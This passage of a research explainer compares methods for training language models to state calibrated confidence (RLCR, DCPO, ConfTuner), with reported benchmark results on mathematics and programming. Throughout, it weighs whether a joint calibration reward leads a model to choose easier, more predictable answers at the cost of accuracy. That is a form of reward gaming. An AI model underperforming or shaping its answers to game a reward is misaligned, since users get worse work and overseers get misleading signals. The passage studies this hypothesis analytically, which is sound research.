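Another way to keep a model from making its answers easier is to fine-tune only its stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens. Its developers report that it also works for GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. A model that only judges GPT-4o's answers can't make those answers easier.

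### Separate rewards in one model

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates the rewards for correctness and calibration from the start of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies to the tokens before the marker. The confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. With equal weights, if six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

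One reward applies only to the answer tokens and the other only to the confidence tokens, so an answer isn't rewarded for being predictable. Training the confidence can still change the answers, because the same weights produce both, but the confidence reward doesn't favour changes that make answers easier to judge.

Tan and colleagues object that this confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that can't tell which of its responses are right gets the highest expected reward by stating 0.875, the more common target, although its true chance of being right is 0.75.

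Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in training when a model is overconfident. Models tend to be more confident in right responses than in wrong ones, so a model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer right responses. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with an average confidence of 0.95, and the wrong ones average 0.85. Overall confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 too high. If training makes 60 per cent of the responses right, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. Greater accuracy improves calibration in this example, so the two don't always conflict when a model is overconfident.

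Experiments are needed to show whether it occurs in practice. The table shows results after training on mathematics problems, averaged over five tests and separately for the two AIME competitions, which are the hardest.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | AIME 2024: accuracy | AUROC | AIME 2025: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.37 | 40.0% | 0.56 | 28.3% | 0.57 |
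| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 | 32.8% | 0.82 | 24.1% | 0.62 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 | 41.6% | 0.91 | 28.3% | 0.95 |

The correctness-only model in the table also had to state its confidence. When the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities instead, its accuracy averaged 60.4 per cent. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from asking the model to state its confidence, not from the reward.

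RLCR was more accurate than the correctness-only model in the table on the three easier tests, so its whole loss came from AIME. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so RLCR lost about two problems in one competition and one in the other. But RLCR also lost more accuracy on harder programming tests. It lowered accuracy from 32.0 to 26.7 per cent on one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, and from 27.8 to 24.8 per cent on another. On the much easier HumanEval+, it lowered accuracy only from 94.4 to 93.1 per cent. DCPO stayed within 0.6 points of correctness-only training on all three programming tests.

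If RLCR favoured predictable answers, we would expect the model to do worse on hard questions, where small errors of judgement matter most. But it could also do worse because it learned hard problems more slowly, since RLCR gives little reward for raising a low chance of success. Inspecting the answers would help to decide between these explanations. Trivial answers would suggest that RLCR favoured predictability, while serious attempts would suggest slow learning.

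The training algorithm may also be responsible. DCPO uses standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and this can push confidence to extremes. Ma and colleagues report that their RLCR model's confidences collapsed towards extreme values. Damani and colleagues left out the division and found confidences spread across the whole range. If the RLCR runs in the comparison kept the division, they tested a poor version of RLCR.

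Removing the separation from DCPO itself gives a cleaner comparison. Accuracy fell from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent, and calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Calibration should have improved if the model had used the link to choose more predictable answers, so this looks more like interference between two training signals. But this version still used the distance to a target, so the result may not hold for a Brier score.

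### The case for joint training

Damani and colleagues argue that learning to answer and learning to judge can help each other. A model that does both can use the internal representations that produced the solution to estimate its confidence. It has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve throughout training, which may teach it something more general than a classifier learns from a fixed set of outputs. The two rewards may also provide complementary signals.

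The best evidence from the RLCR experiments comes from tasks outside training. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on six other datasets, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the separate classifiers and 0.57 for the model with separately trained confidence. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while the others ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. Four of the six datasets consist of mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for vaguer answers. The advantage was smaller after training on mathematics. Plain RLCR had an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects, compared with 0.57 for the better classifier, and their Brier scores were equal.

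The gains also appeared with other starting models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR and correctness-only training gave almost the same accuracy on other tasks (65.6 and 65.5 per cent), but AUROC was 0.71 with RLCR and 0.62 without it. With OLMo-2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

RLCR's confidence also reflects more than the difficulty of the question. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by its confidence, this weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. An estimate based only on the question would give every answer the same weight, so the weighted vote would match the ordinary one. Confidence also varied more between different solutions to the same question than between repeated analyses of one solution.

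Most of these benefits don't require a calibration reward for the answer. DCPO also uses one model for both tasks and trains its confidence on answers that keep improving. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence on answers that didn't come from the current model, calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.22 and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. This supports the argument for letting answers and confidence develop together.

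DCPO's published results test models only on the subject they were trained on, either mathematics or programming, so they don't show whether its confidence transfers to other subjects as well as RLCR's does. To find out, researchers could train two copies of the same base model with RLCR's reward and test both on new subjects. The Brier score would affect every token in one copy, but only the analysis and confidence tokens in the other. If the second copy's confidence transferred equally well, there would be little reason to let the calibration reward influence the answers.
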